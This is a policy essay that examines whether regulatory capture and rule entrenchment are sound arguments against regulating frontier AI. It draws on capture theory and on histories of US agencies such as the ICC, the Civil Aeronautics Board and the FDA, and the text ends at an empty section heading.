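# Regulatory capture and entrenchment as arguments against regulating frontier AI

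## The argument and the rules it is aimed at

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since about 2023, governments have argued over whether those companies need rules beyond the laws that apply to every business. Opponents of such rules often make two arguments that are much older than AI. The first is that legislatures and agencies seldom return to a rule once they have made it, so a mistaken rule lasts. The second is that regulators come over time to serve the firms they regulate, which economists call regulatory capture. If both are true, a government that tries to make frontier AI safer may end up with outdated rules that suit the largest companies, and it might have done better to make none.

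*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by academics, think-tank researchers and staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made an early and detailed case for special rules. It defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. It argues that such models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after its release, and the capabilities spread. It proposes safety standards for developers, registration and reporting so that officials can see what companies are doing, and ways to enforce the standards, with licensing as one option.

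### Four kinds of rule

Most proposals since then come down to disclosure, third-party audit, licensing or liability, or some mixture of them.

Disclosure rules require a developer to tell the government or the public about its models and safety practices. HB 286, a 2026 Utah bill, is typical. It would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader opposing it. A LessWrong post, *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, argues that a duty to publish a plan might help because having a plan makes a company a little safer and because outsiders who can read the plan can press for a better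 one. The post rates this as a minor gain, since most frontier companies already publish such plans.

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a developer's safety practices. Developers currently do much of their own testing, so they are the main judges of their models' safety. An auditor would check whether their safeguards exist and work.

Under licensing, a developer needs official approval before it trains or releases a model. In the Cato Institute podcast *AI must we act now*, the economist Ryan Bourne compared this to how the US Food and Drug Administration handles drugs, since the company would have to convince a regulator that its model was safe enough. His guest John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, predicted that the regulator would start by checking the model's answers about disputed elections. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the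 Trump administration already runs a "de facto AI model licensing system". It wants Congress to set out any power to restrict a model in a statute, with judicial review.

Liability applies after a model has harmed someone. That person sues, and a court decides whether the developer must pay. Ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, already allows some such suits; the proposals would set out in statute who pays and when. In a roadmap summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for AI liability rules, mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. An argument about how regulators behave applies more to licensing than to liability, because licensing requires an official to decide on every model, while liability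 needs courts but no new agency.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Its AI Act has a special category for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. Article 55 (examined in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*) requires providers of these models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the supervisory body inside the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act by demanding documents, evaluating models itself, requiring providers to restrict or withdraw them, and imposing fines. Providers do not need its approval before releasing a model. In the United States the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since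 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, are mainly disclosure laws centred on safety plans and incident reports. Illinois also requires safety audits, and in October 2026 California adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

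At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The one-page accord has four layers: controls that monitor a model in training and in use and keep it from hacking other systems; an internal team that checks the controls; an independent outside auditor; and an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and set standards themselves, and Crowell & Moring notes that such meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns. On legislation, the accord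 states only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. An executive order of June 2026 had already set up a voluntary government review of new models before release.

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The version introduced in July would have barred states from adding their own obligations in those areas. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The November elections improved the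 prospects of a federal law but did not settle its contents. Democrats won at least 259 House seats against 173, 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and six more governorships for a total of 30, as Lau and colleagues report. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry. The Associated Press found no consensus on the core of a bill, or on whether federal law should displace state law, in a report that the television station WPXI carried in December.

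### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument against all of this runs as follows.

1. Legislatures and agencies seldom re-examine their rules, so a rule tends to stay in force after its reasons have weakened.
2. Regulated firms capture their regulators over time, so that policy comes to serve the firms against the public interest.
3. Both tendencies are at least as strong for frontier AI as for other industries.
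4. The harm that results from stale and captured rules exceeds the harm that the rules prevent.

Therefore governments should not regulate frontier AI.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Dickinson (2026) makes nearly the whole case. For the first premise, he cites ossification, in which US agencies must go through so much procedure to write a rule that they avoid updating the ones they have. For the second, he observes that a few firms with a great deal at stake organise better than a public in which each person has little at stake. For the third, he argues that the technology moves fast and there are things officials cannot know about it, so they guess at its path and turn to the industry's own experts. He concludes that however fast technology moves, "the law must not chase it".

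In this debate, "do not regulate" means having no rules specific to frontier AI. Dickinson would leave contract law, criminal law and suits for damages in place and let judges apply them to AI case by case. He opposes new law made for a new technology, though not absolutely, since he allows legal change that is "rare, modest, and general".

The first three premises establish only that a rule will do more harm over its life than its text suggests. The fourth compares that harm with the harm the rule prevents. Because the argument concludes that governments should make no rules, the fourth premise has to hold for every rule a legislature could realistically pass, even a bare duty to report accidents. Someone who thinks it holds for licensing but not for incident reporting has an argument only against licensing.

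The first two premises also seem to conflict. The first premise is that rules don't change, but a captured regulator does change them, in the industry's favour. Both premises can be true if a rule gets attention only when some organised interest wants it changed.

### Three weaker conclusions

Several people who share these worries do not reject regulation altogether. One position is to regulate later. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, takes this position in *Should the Federal Government Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (Abbott 2024), answering "no, not at this time". He argues that criminal and civil law already apply to AI, and cites a Justice Department investigation into the use of pricing software to fix rents. His answer is limited to the present, and a new kind of harm that existing law could not reach would be a reason to revisit it.

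David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI and still an adviser, has worked to limit AI regulation. He bargained over the reach of the June 2026 order on pre-release review rather than blocking it. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), he secured a 30-day window, kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, and pushed for a sentence stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks called the cut a "game changer" because the companies could now comply without delaying their models.

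The policy writer Dean Ball would regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. He explains why with a hypothetical in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in Hyperdimensional. Suppose California creates an office to guard against catastrophic risks from frontier models, as the 2024 bill SB 1047 proposed, and the catastrophes do not come. The staff still have to show their worth. Meanwhile, parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions ask legislators to act. The office has no authority over education, but it does over the models that parents are using. It finds fault with a developer's safety paperwork, perhaps the state sues, and grateful legislators give the office more staff and wider powers. Nobody in the story is corrupt, and the office is captured by established groups that AI threatens,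 not by AI companies. Ball's objection therefore leaves room for rules on conduct, such as a law against using a model for fraud.

### Two things called entrenchment

Writers on both sides say that regulation "entrenches", but they use the word in two senses. One, called rule entrenchment here, is that a rule stays in force, unexamined, after the reasons for it have weakened. This is the first premise above. The other, incumbent protection, is that a rule shields established firms from new competitors.

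The history of the June order shows how the fear of rule entrenchment works in practice. Trump was due to sign a version of it in May 2026, but Lawfare reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, after a telephone call from Sacks. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), he told the president that voluntary vetting would act as a licensing regime in all but name, and that a future administration might easily make it mandatory. The order responded to the models' growing skill at cyberattack. If defences caught up and successive administrations kept the review anyway, that would be rule entrenchment. Sacks feared that the review would grow as well as last, but both fears come from the expectation that officials will build on an existing procedure without asking whether they still need it.

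Dickinson illustrates incumbent protection with an example from social media. Mississippi passed a law that requires platforms to verify their users' ages. The largest platforms can afford to comply, but Bluesky, a small competitor, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, also a small competitor, said it did not have the means to comply. Smaller AI developers have made a similar complaint about Washington. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that they were unhappy after the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies to discuss rules for frontier models.

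One rule can do both kinds of damage, but the remedies differ. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, works against rule entrenchment. It does little for a small firm such as Bluesky, which might be unable to afford compliance even if legislators rewrote the law every year.

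## What regulatory capture is

The argument's second premise is that regulated firms capture their regulators, but people in the AI debate mean different things by "capture". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, uses the popular meaning, in which a company that cannot repeal a law takes control of the officials who enforce it. The column accuses Anthropic of attempting this by asking Congress to require outside audits, which a large company can afford more easily than a startup.

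Researchers use a broader definition. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as occurring when a policy outcome goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The outcome can be a rule that is too strict, such as a licensing requirement that keeps out new firms, a rule that is too weak, or no rule at all. Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI consider only rules that are too strict.

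Suppose an agency requires AI developers to run a certain safety test and later drops the requirement. This is capture if the test was useful and officials dropped it because developers pressed them to. If a developer persuaded the agency to drop a useless test, that was lobbying but not capture, because the public lost nothing. If the test was useful but officials dropped it because they misread the evidence, with no help from industry, they made an honest mistake.

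Corruption and rent-seeking overlap with capture. Corruption is the abuse of public office for private gain, and an official who takes a developer's money to drop a useful test is both corrupt and captured. But capture doesn't require a crime. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their edited book on capture, think that outright purchase of influence is the exception in the United States and that unspoken exchanges, through campaign contributions or the prospect of an industry job, are far more typical. Rent-seeking means spending resources to gain income through government favour rather than by producing something of value. A company that spends $10 million lobbying for a tariff that legislators reject has sought rents without achieving capture.

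Close contact between companies and officials is weak evidence of capture by itself. The legal scholar Reiss (2014) objects that the word "capture" stigmatises such relationships from the start and so hides their benefits. An agency that oversees frontier models will need developers to explain how the models work, and those explanations can improve its rules.

### Stigler's thesis

The theory owes most to George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but economists have associated it with him ever since.

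Stigler began with the government's power to compel, which no company has. An industry can seek four favours from a government: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes for its product or promote goods that people use with it, and fixed prices. An industry that gets a cash subsidy has to share it with every firm that enters to collect it. His example was the American limit on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they hadn't had to share it with new refiners. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. People who fear that OpenAI or Anthropic would welcome a licensing regime are applying this idea.

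Stigler also thought that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does, which fits that fear less well. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8 percent. However, he described this as typical of industries with many firms, and few companies build frontier models.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states had set for trucks by the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances, so he predicted stricter limits in states where the average rail haul was short. He also predicted looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. The limits varied in the directions he predicted, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.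 But a state with poor roads has a good public reason to keep heavy trucks off them, so an honest legislature would also have produced part of this pattern.

Stigler's critics object mainly to his view that researchers should infer a law's true purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that this makes his theory nearly impossible to refute. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. An article in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, praises Stigler's paper but lists his most famous sentence as the first example of his overclaiming.

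### Why five firms can beat 250 million people

Stigler also had to explain why voters put up with rules that cost them money. Voters cannot hold a referendum on every import quota, so they elect representatives and give them wide discretion. The industry has the representatives' attention because it is better organised. Stigler took this point from Mancur Olson, the economist who wrote *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). As ProMarket (2021) summarises it, the more compact group is better at acting together. Olson argued that every member of a group gains from a successful campaign whether or not she helped pay for it, so each member of a large group is tempted to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member's share of the gain may exceed the cost of the whole campaign, and the others notice who has not paid.

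A rule might be worth $500 million to five firms and cost 250 million people $2 each. The total gain equals the total loss, but each firm gains $100 million. One firm could pay for a $5 million lobbying campaign by itself and expect to profit if the campaign raised the chance of winning by more than five percentage points. A citizen who spends half an hour writing to her senator uses time worth more than $2. If 2.5 million people gave $2 each, they could match the firm's $5 million. But someone has to find and persuade them, and anyone who refuses to give still avoids the $2 loss if the campaign succeeds.

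The same arithmetic applies to stopping a rule. Suppose five AI developers would each save $100 million if Congress dropped a testing requirement, while 250 million people would each bear a small extra risk that they would pay $2 to avoid. Each developer again has far more reason to act than any member of the public. Olson's logic therefore gives at least as much reason to expect industry to fight a costly safety rule as to seek a protective one.

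The example shows who has a motive, but not who wins. A sixth company that would lose $80 million from the rule has almost as much reason to fight it as each of the five has to support it. According to Carpenter and Moss, economists since Stigler have built models in which several such groups compete, but the idea that interested parties buy policy has remained central to those models.

### What a regulator has to sell

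Olson's argument covers legislatures, but agencies are supposed to be expert and independent of such pressure. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), the French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained what an industry might want from a regulatory agency. Their model has three parties: a firm, an agency that oversees it, and Congress, which decides how much to pay the firm for its work.

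1. The firm's cost is C = β − e, where β is the cost it would have without special effort and e is the saving it makes by working hard. The firm knows both, and Congress sees only the total, C.
2. An efficient firm, with a low β, can take things easy and pass for an inefficient one. To make it work hard, Congress has to let it keep some extra profit. Call this profit R.
3. The agency sometimes obtains proof of the firm's true β. It can show Congress the proof or hide it, but it cannot forge it. If Congress sees that the firm is efficient, it stops paying R.
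4. An efficient firm therefore gains R if the agency stays silent, and would give up to R for the silence. It may have to pay in clumsy ways, such as a job for an official later on. If a favour worth $1 to the official costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, the most the official can receive is R/(1 + λ).
5. Congress can reward the agency by at least that amount for disclosing what it finds. It can also shrink R by asking the firm for less effort, which leaves less to hide but makes the work more expensive.

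Suppose, leaving effort aside, that a job costs an efficient firm $80 million and an inefficient one $100 million. If Congress can't tell which firm it has, it pays $100 million and an efficient firm keeps $20 million. With λ equal to 1, the firm could offer an official favours worth up to $10 million to keep quiet. If outsiders could estimate the cost to within $2 million, the most it could offer would be $1 million. The danger is therefore greater when Congress knows less, because the agency's silence is worth more to the firm. The public also loses when no deal takes place, since preventing one requires either the reward or the weaker incentive.

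In frontier AI, the secret would more likely be a test result than a cost. An agency might learn that a model is better at planning cyberattacks than its developer has admitted, and publishing that finding might delay a profitable release by months. The developer would then have a reason to buy the agency's silence. If the agency doesn't know the result, the developer can keep it secret without the agency's help. Better-informed officials are therefore harder to fool, but developers have more reason to capture them unless someone outside the agency can check what they report.

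Carpenter and Moss are sceptical of this theory. They write that the book in which Laffont and Tirole set out their wider theory offers no specific empirical test of capture, and that such models have limited application to the kinds of capture that matter most for policy. Reliance on industry knowledge can also be mistaken for capture. In a chapter that Moss and Carpenter summarise, the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that regulators of a complex industry may need its information so badly that their decisions seem to favour it even when they are pursuing the public interest. Such regulation may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

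### Allies and shared assumptions

An industry can influence regulation without bargaining with an official. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance he called "bootleggers and Baptists". American Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, did better business when legal shops were shut. The Baptists supplied a moral reason that politicians could give in public, and the bootleggers could lobby quietly for the same law. Yandle thought such a coalition would succeed more often than either group alone.

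The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this idea to AI. It casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers, though it accepts that many of the advocates are sincere. It argues that smaller rivals end up with higher costs, the same outcome as if industry had lobbied for the rule directly. It may be right about the costs, but such a coalition does not by itself meet either condition of the definition. The advocates may be correct about the danger, in which case the rule serves the public even if a large company also likes it. And if the company did nothing to bring the rule about, it benefited by luck. Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of alliance, in which people who sincerely value open research make the public case and companies that want lower costs do the lobbying.

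The legal scholar James Kwak described a subtler route he called cultural capture, in which regulators come to share the industry's view and believe that acting on it serves the public. Wei and colleagues list his three channels. Officials are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people they see as having higher status, and people in their social networks. An official who trained with a laboratory's researchers, admires their work and meets them at weekends could be influenced through all three without receiving anything from the laboratory.

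Cultural capture is hard to tell apart from ordinary persuasion, since an official may agree with a company because the company is right. Carpenter and Moss accept that cultural capture is real but require the same proof as for any other kind of capture, namely that the resulting policy harmed the public and that firms set out to shape opinion for their own benefit. They also expect it to weaken rules more often than it strengthens them, because a whole industry can unite behind a message of lower costs, while a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others.

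### Weak capture, strong capture and proof

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if industry influence makes a regulation worse but leaves the public better off than with no regulation. They call it strong if the public would be better off without the regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency. In the later chapter they put this in symbols. Let B be the benefit of a regulation, K its ordinary cost and C the loss from capture. The regulation is still worth having if

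B − K − C ≥ η,

where η is the smallest net benefit that would justify a policy. Capture is strong when the left side falls below η.

Suppose a rule has benefits of $900 million and costs of $400 million, and η is zero. If capture wastes $300 million, the public is still $200 million ahead and the capture is weak. If it wastes $600 million, the public is $100 million behind and the capture is strong. Whether capture is weak or strong depends on the rule's value as well as the amount of industry influence, so a small distortion can make a barely worthwhile rule harmful, while a very valuable rule can remain beneficial despite a large one.

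In these terms, the second premise of the argument against AI regulation establishes only that C is above zero. The fourth requires C plus the cost of stale rules to be at least as large as B − K. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture quite rare. Their suspicion is based on a set of mostly American case studies, so it cannot settle the question for a new industry.

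Their standard of proof has three parts. Someone who alleges capture should

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat (a "defeasible" account, in their word);
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's; and
- show that the industry acted deliberately to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

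Neither a motive nor a benefit to a company is enough to show regulatory capture. The Townhall column offers a motive and evidence of action, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked Congress to require audits. But Congress had not passed such a requirement, and the column does not weigh what audits might prevent against what they would cost. Its warning about capture may be worth heeding, but it does not show that capture has occurred.

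The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book Carpenter and Moss edited, calls their definition "exceptionally demanding". It says the editors themselves seem to admit that perhaps no case meets the definition without controversy, including the Civil Aeronautics Board, the old airline regulator that critics of capture cite most often. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real capture, but they think false accusations are the more common error. Their standard suits a historian better than a legislator, because Congress has to decide on an AI rule before anyone could have captured it. Congress therefore needs an estimate of how likely capture is and how much harm it would do.

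### Three hard cases

Some rules help both the public and established firms. The economist Sam Peltzman gives two examples in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Companies must prove to the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective. This may protect patients, but it also favors large drug companies, because the cost is smaller relative to their size. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make banks safer, but its administrative costs led many small banks to close. Neither example proves capture, because protecting established firms may be a side effect of a rule that is worth having.

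Lobbying by large firms becomes capture if it makes the rule worse. Suppose an audit rule for AI developers would bring the public a net benefit of $500 million, but the biggest developers persuade Congress to add paperwork that catches no dangerous models and that small rivals can't afford. If the net benefit falls to $200 million, the public is still better off than with no rule, but worse off than with the original one. This is weak capture, and removing the paperwork would be a better remedy than repealing the rule. However, an observer can't recognise weak capture without knowing what the rule would have looked like without the lobbying.

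Companies can also weaken a law until it protects no one. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and think it is probably now considerably more common than industry efforts to expand regulation. Wei and colleagues include the complete absence of rules among the possible outcomes of capture. This is a problem for anyone who cites capture as a reason to have no AI rules, because companies may have used capture to prevent those rules. When corrosive capture is strong, Carpenter and Moss would often replace the regulation with a stricter one instead of abolishing it.

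A weak rule does not by itself prove capture. Legislators may have compromised, or voters may have wanted light regulation, and Carpenter and Moss are slower to call it capture when elected representatives loosen a rule than when an agency does. For example, David Sacks won a shorter review period in the executive order of June 2026, which clearly helped the industry. To call that capture, a critic would also have to show that companies pushed for the change and that the longer review's benefit to public safety would have outweighed the harm from delay.

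The last case is a rule that industry wrote from the start. The columnist Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, says that "capture" is the wrong word for this. He argues that big business does not need to capture the regulations because it fathered them and already has "custody". He still calls the result "regulatory robbery". His objection has force against the popular meaning of capture, in which companies take over an agency that started out independent.

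This objection has less force against the broader definition, which covers statutes as well as agencies. Stigler spoke of industries acquiring regulation, and Carpenter and Moss point out that his classic examples were mostly laws that legislatures passed. A rule that companies wrote and that harms the public meets both conditions. A rule isn't capture just because companies wrote it, since a company's engineers might draft a sound technical standard that officials could not have written.

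The right remedy still depends on when capture happens. A ban on officials taking jobs in the industry might help if companies win over an agency gradually, but it would do nothing about a statute that favoured them from the start. The second premise as worded covers only capture "over time", so Carney's version also broadens it to include rules that were bad from the beginning.

### Disagreement about the public interest

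All of these judgements depend on knowing what the public interest is. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, calls capture a "much-abused" idea and argues for using it more rigorously. Carpenter and Moss describe measuring the public interest either by what majorities repeatedly vote for or by adding up costs and benefits as economists do. The two measures can conflict, for instance if voters support an AI rule that costs more than it saves, and Carpenter and Moss don't choose between them.

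Even people who agree to weigh the costs and benefits of regulating frontier AI will disagree about the numbers. Suppose a rule costs the public $1 billion by delaying new models, but reduces the probability of a disaster that would do $500 billion of damage. If the probability falls by one percentage point, the expected benefit is $5 billion and the public gains, but if it falls by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected benefit is $50 million and the public loses.

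On the first estimate, companies have captured policy if they successfully lobby to kill the rule, and on the second, if they successfully lobby to pass it. Two people could therefore agree about every meeting and campaign contribution and still accuse opposite sides of capture. Companies can exploit this, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's interests. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, anyone who makes such an accusation about a frontier safety rule would have to say how much danger the rule removes. The Townhall column gives no estimate.

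## Whether regulators are captured over time

The argument's second premise is that an agency may start out independent but ends up serving the firms it regulates. Evidence that an agency favours industry today does not establish this, because the agency may have favoured industry from the start. The difference matters to legislators because a better statute could keep a new agency from favouring industry at the outset, but it would only delay capture if agencies drift toward industry whatever their statutes require.

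### Bernstein's life cycle

The political scientist Marver Bernstein made the classic argument that regulators are captured over time in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), a study of the American commissions that regulated railroads, airlines, broadcasting and other industries. He thought these commissions passed through four stages.

1. **Gestation.** People with a grievance campaign for a law, often for twenty years or more. Congress eventually passes one, but it is a compromise and its aims are vague.
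2. **Youth.** The new commission is eager and inexperienced. The industry has better lawyers and fights its powers in court. The campaigners, who think they have won, turn to other causes.
3. **Maturity.** Without allies, the commissioners avoid fights they might lose. They rely on precedent, and come to see the industry's health as their own responsibility.
4. **Old age.** Procedure and backlogs take up the commission's time, Congress becomes reluctant to fund it, and it protects the established firms. This lasts until a scandal or an emergency brings reform.

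*A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (Weingast, 1978) explains the theory of capture over time in terms of political rewards, without requiring bribery at any stage. While a mass movement cares about an issue, politicians gain by helping it. When the movement fades, only the industry still rewards them, and they let it take over the agency.

### The Interstate Commerce Commission

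The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads, comes closest to following these stages. In *The Marasmus of the ICC* ("marasmus" is a medical term for wasting away), Huntington (1952) traced the agency's history by identifying who supported it at each point. Farmers and commercial shippers had campaigned for it because railroads charged them exorbitant and discriminatory rates. For its first two decades, the railroads and the courts severely hampered it. After a 1906 law let it set maximum rates, it ended the worst abuses.

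The Commission then lost its allies. Its success had left shippers with less to complain about, and they lost interest. Farmers lost political weight as people moved to the cities, and after the First World War neither Harding nor Coolidge was likely to favour restrictive regulation. The Commission also needed the railroads' cooperation to run its growing programme. From about 1920, Huntington argues, it turned to them for support. In the 1890s Richard Olney, a lawyer who later became attorney general, had already expected the Commission to shield the railroads from the public and from rash laws that would hurt them.

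The railroads then wanted the ICC to regulate trucks. In 1932 the Commission acknowledged that shippers had hardly asked for protection from high trucking rates and that the demand came chiefly from railroads, which wanted minimum rates, but it endorsed regulation anyway. The main farm organisations, most groups of industrial shippers and, at first, most truckers opposed it, but Congress passed the law in 1935. Five years later Congress gave the ICC control over inland shipping despite similar opposition. The railroads defended the Commission in return. In 1950 the president proposed giving more authority within several commissions to chairmen he would appoint. Railroad witnesses and their associates dominated the hearings on the ICC plan, and the Senate blocked it by 66 votes to 13, but five days later let nearly identical plans for two other commissions go through.

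This is good evidence of drift. The people Congress created the ICC to protect opposed the trucking law, while the railroads openly worked for it, so the case nearly meets even Carpenter and Moss's demanding standard of proof. But Huntington's account depends on the Commission having been independent at first. The historian Gabriel Kolko later argued that many railroad leaders had wanted federal regulation all along. If he was right, the Commission started out closer to the railroads and drifted less.

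In *The ICC Re-Examined*, Huntington defended his proposal to move the regulatory functions of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) into the Department of Commerce, under the general guidance of the Secretary. He did not conclude that the government should stop regulating transport. His proposal fits his diagnosis, since an agency outside the president's control has to find its own protectors. Congress eventually went further, loosening railroad and trucking regulation in 1980 and closing the ICC at the end of 1995.

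The timing of capture also matters. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had existed for 33 years before it began to favor the railroads. Suppose a rule brings the public $100 million a year for ten years, after which industry captures it and it costs the public $50 million a year. Ignoring interest, the rule's total benefits exceed its total costs until its thirtieth year. A rule that is eventually captured can therefore still be worth adopting, provided that somebody can repeal it in time. Timely repeal can't be assumed, since Congress took 60 years to undo most of what the ICC did for the railroads after 1920.

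### Two agencies that did not drift

The critics' favourite example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress created in 1938 to control airline routes and fares. Congress gave permanent licences to the sixteen large airlines, or "trunk carriers", already flying, and the Board admitted no new trunk carriers in the next forty years. A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy found that between 1950 and 1974 the Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to offer scheduled domestic flights and granted none. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the Board's control and charged far less for flights of similar length.

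The Board clearly protected the established airlines from the beginning. The airlines had lobbied for the 1938 law, which favoured them. This is closer to what Carney calls custody than to Bernstein's slow decline. The end of the Board does not fit Bernstein's account either, because after serving the industry for four decades, the Board helped to dismantle its protection within a few years. After Kennedy's hearings, President Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn its chairman, and Kahn began to let airlines compete before Congress had changed the law. Most of the large airlines objected, but Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, and the Board closed at the end of 1984.

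The Minerals Management Service oversaw offshore drilling in the United States when the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in April 2010, killing eleven workers and spilling nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a post on a personal blog, calls the agency a textbook example of capture. According to the post, a federal investigation found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and in some cases illegal payments from companies it regulated, and had rubber-stamped inspection reports. The Obama administration abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones.

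Inspectors did accept gifts, but that does not explain the Deepwater Horizon spill. The inspectors in the best-known findings worked in Lake Charles, Louisiana, while officials in New Orleans approved the permits for the well. The agency's main conflict of interest also dated from its creation in 1982, when it was made responsible for both collecting the government's revenue from drilling and policing its safety. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, doubts that capture explains the agency's record, because Congress and successive presidents also wanted more drilling. If he is right, the agency was mostly doing what elected politicians asked.

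### Agencies that became stricter

Regulation of nuclear power in the United States became less favourable to the industry over time. Until the mid-1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. Congress then split it up and gave regulation to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, the new commission added many safety requirements, and the industry's supporters have complained ever since that it is slow and too strict. According to an executive order of May 2025, only two of the reactors the commission had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Regulation was only one reason, since electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities had forecast and construction costs rose. Still, a commission that served the industry would be unlikely to have such a record.

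Other critics, including Barack Obama as a presidential candidate in 2007, have accused the same commission of capture. Both sides could be partly right, since an agency can be lenient with plants already running and strict with new designs. But growing strictness is a different fault from the one in the second premise and needs a different remedy, because removing industry influence from an agency that is already too cautious might make it more cautious.

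The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fits the life cycle no better. In 1962, more than half a century after it first regulated drugs, Congress tightened the law by requiring companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. It did so after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Daniel Carpenter, one of the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, explains the FDA's conduct in *Reputation and Power* (2010) by its concern for its reputation. When the FDA approves a drug that kills people, the public can see that the agency approved it, but when it delays a good drug, most of the patients who would have benefited never find out. Its officials therefore have a reason to be cautious regardless of what companies want.

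The same concern can produce results that look like capture. In an earlier article, *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter used a mathematical model to show that a regulator may favour established firms without being captured by them. The first drug for a disease may get a quick decision because patients who have no treatment press hard for one, while the fifth gets a slower decision, so the first company keeps its lead. A regulator may also need less time to judge a company whose work it knows. An AI agency could likewise approve a large developer's tenth model faster than a startup's first. Approval times alone would not show whether officials were captured or just familiar with the company.

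### A test of the life cycle

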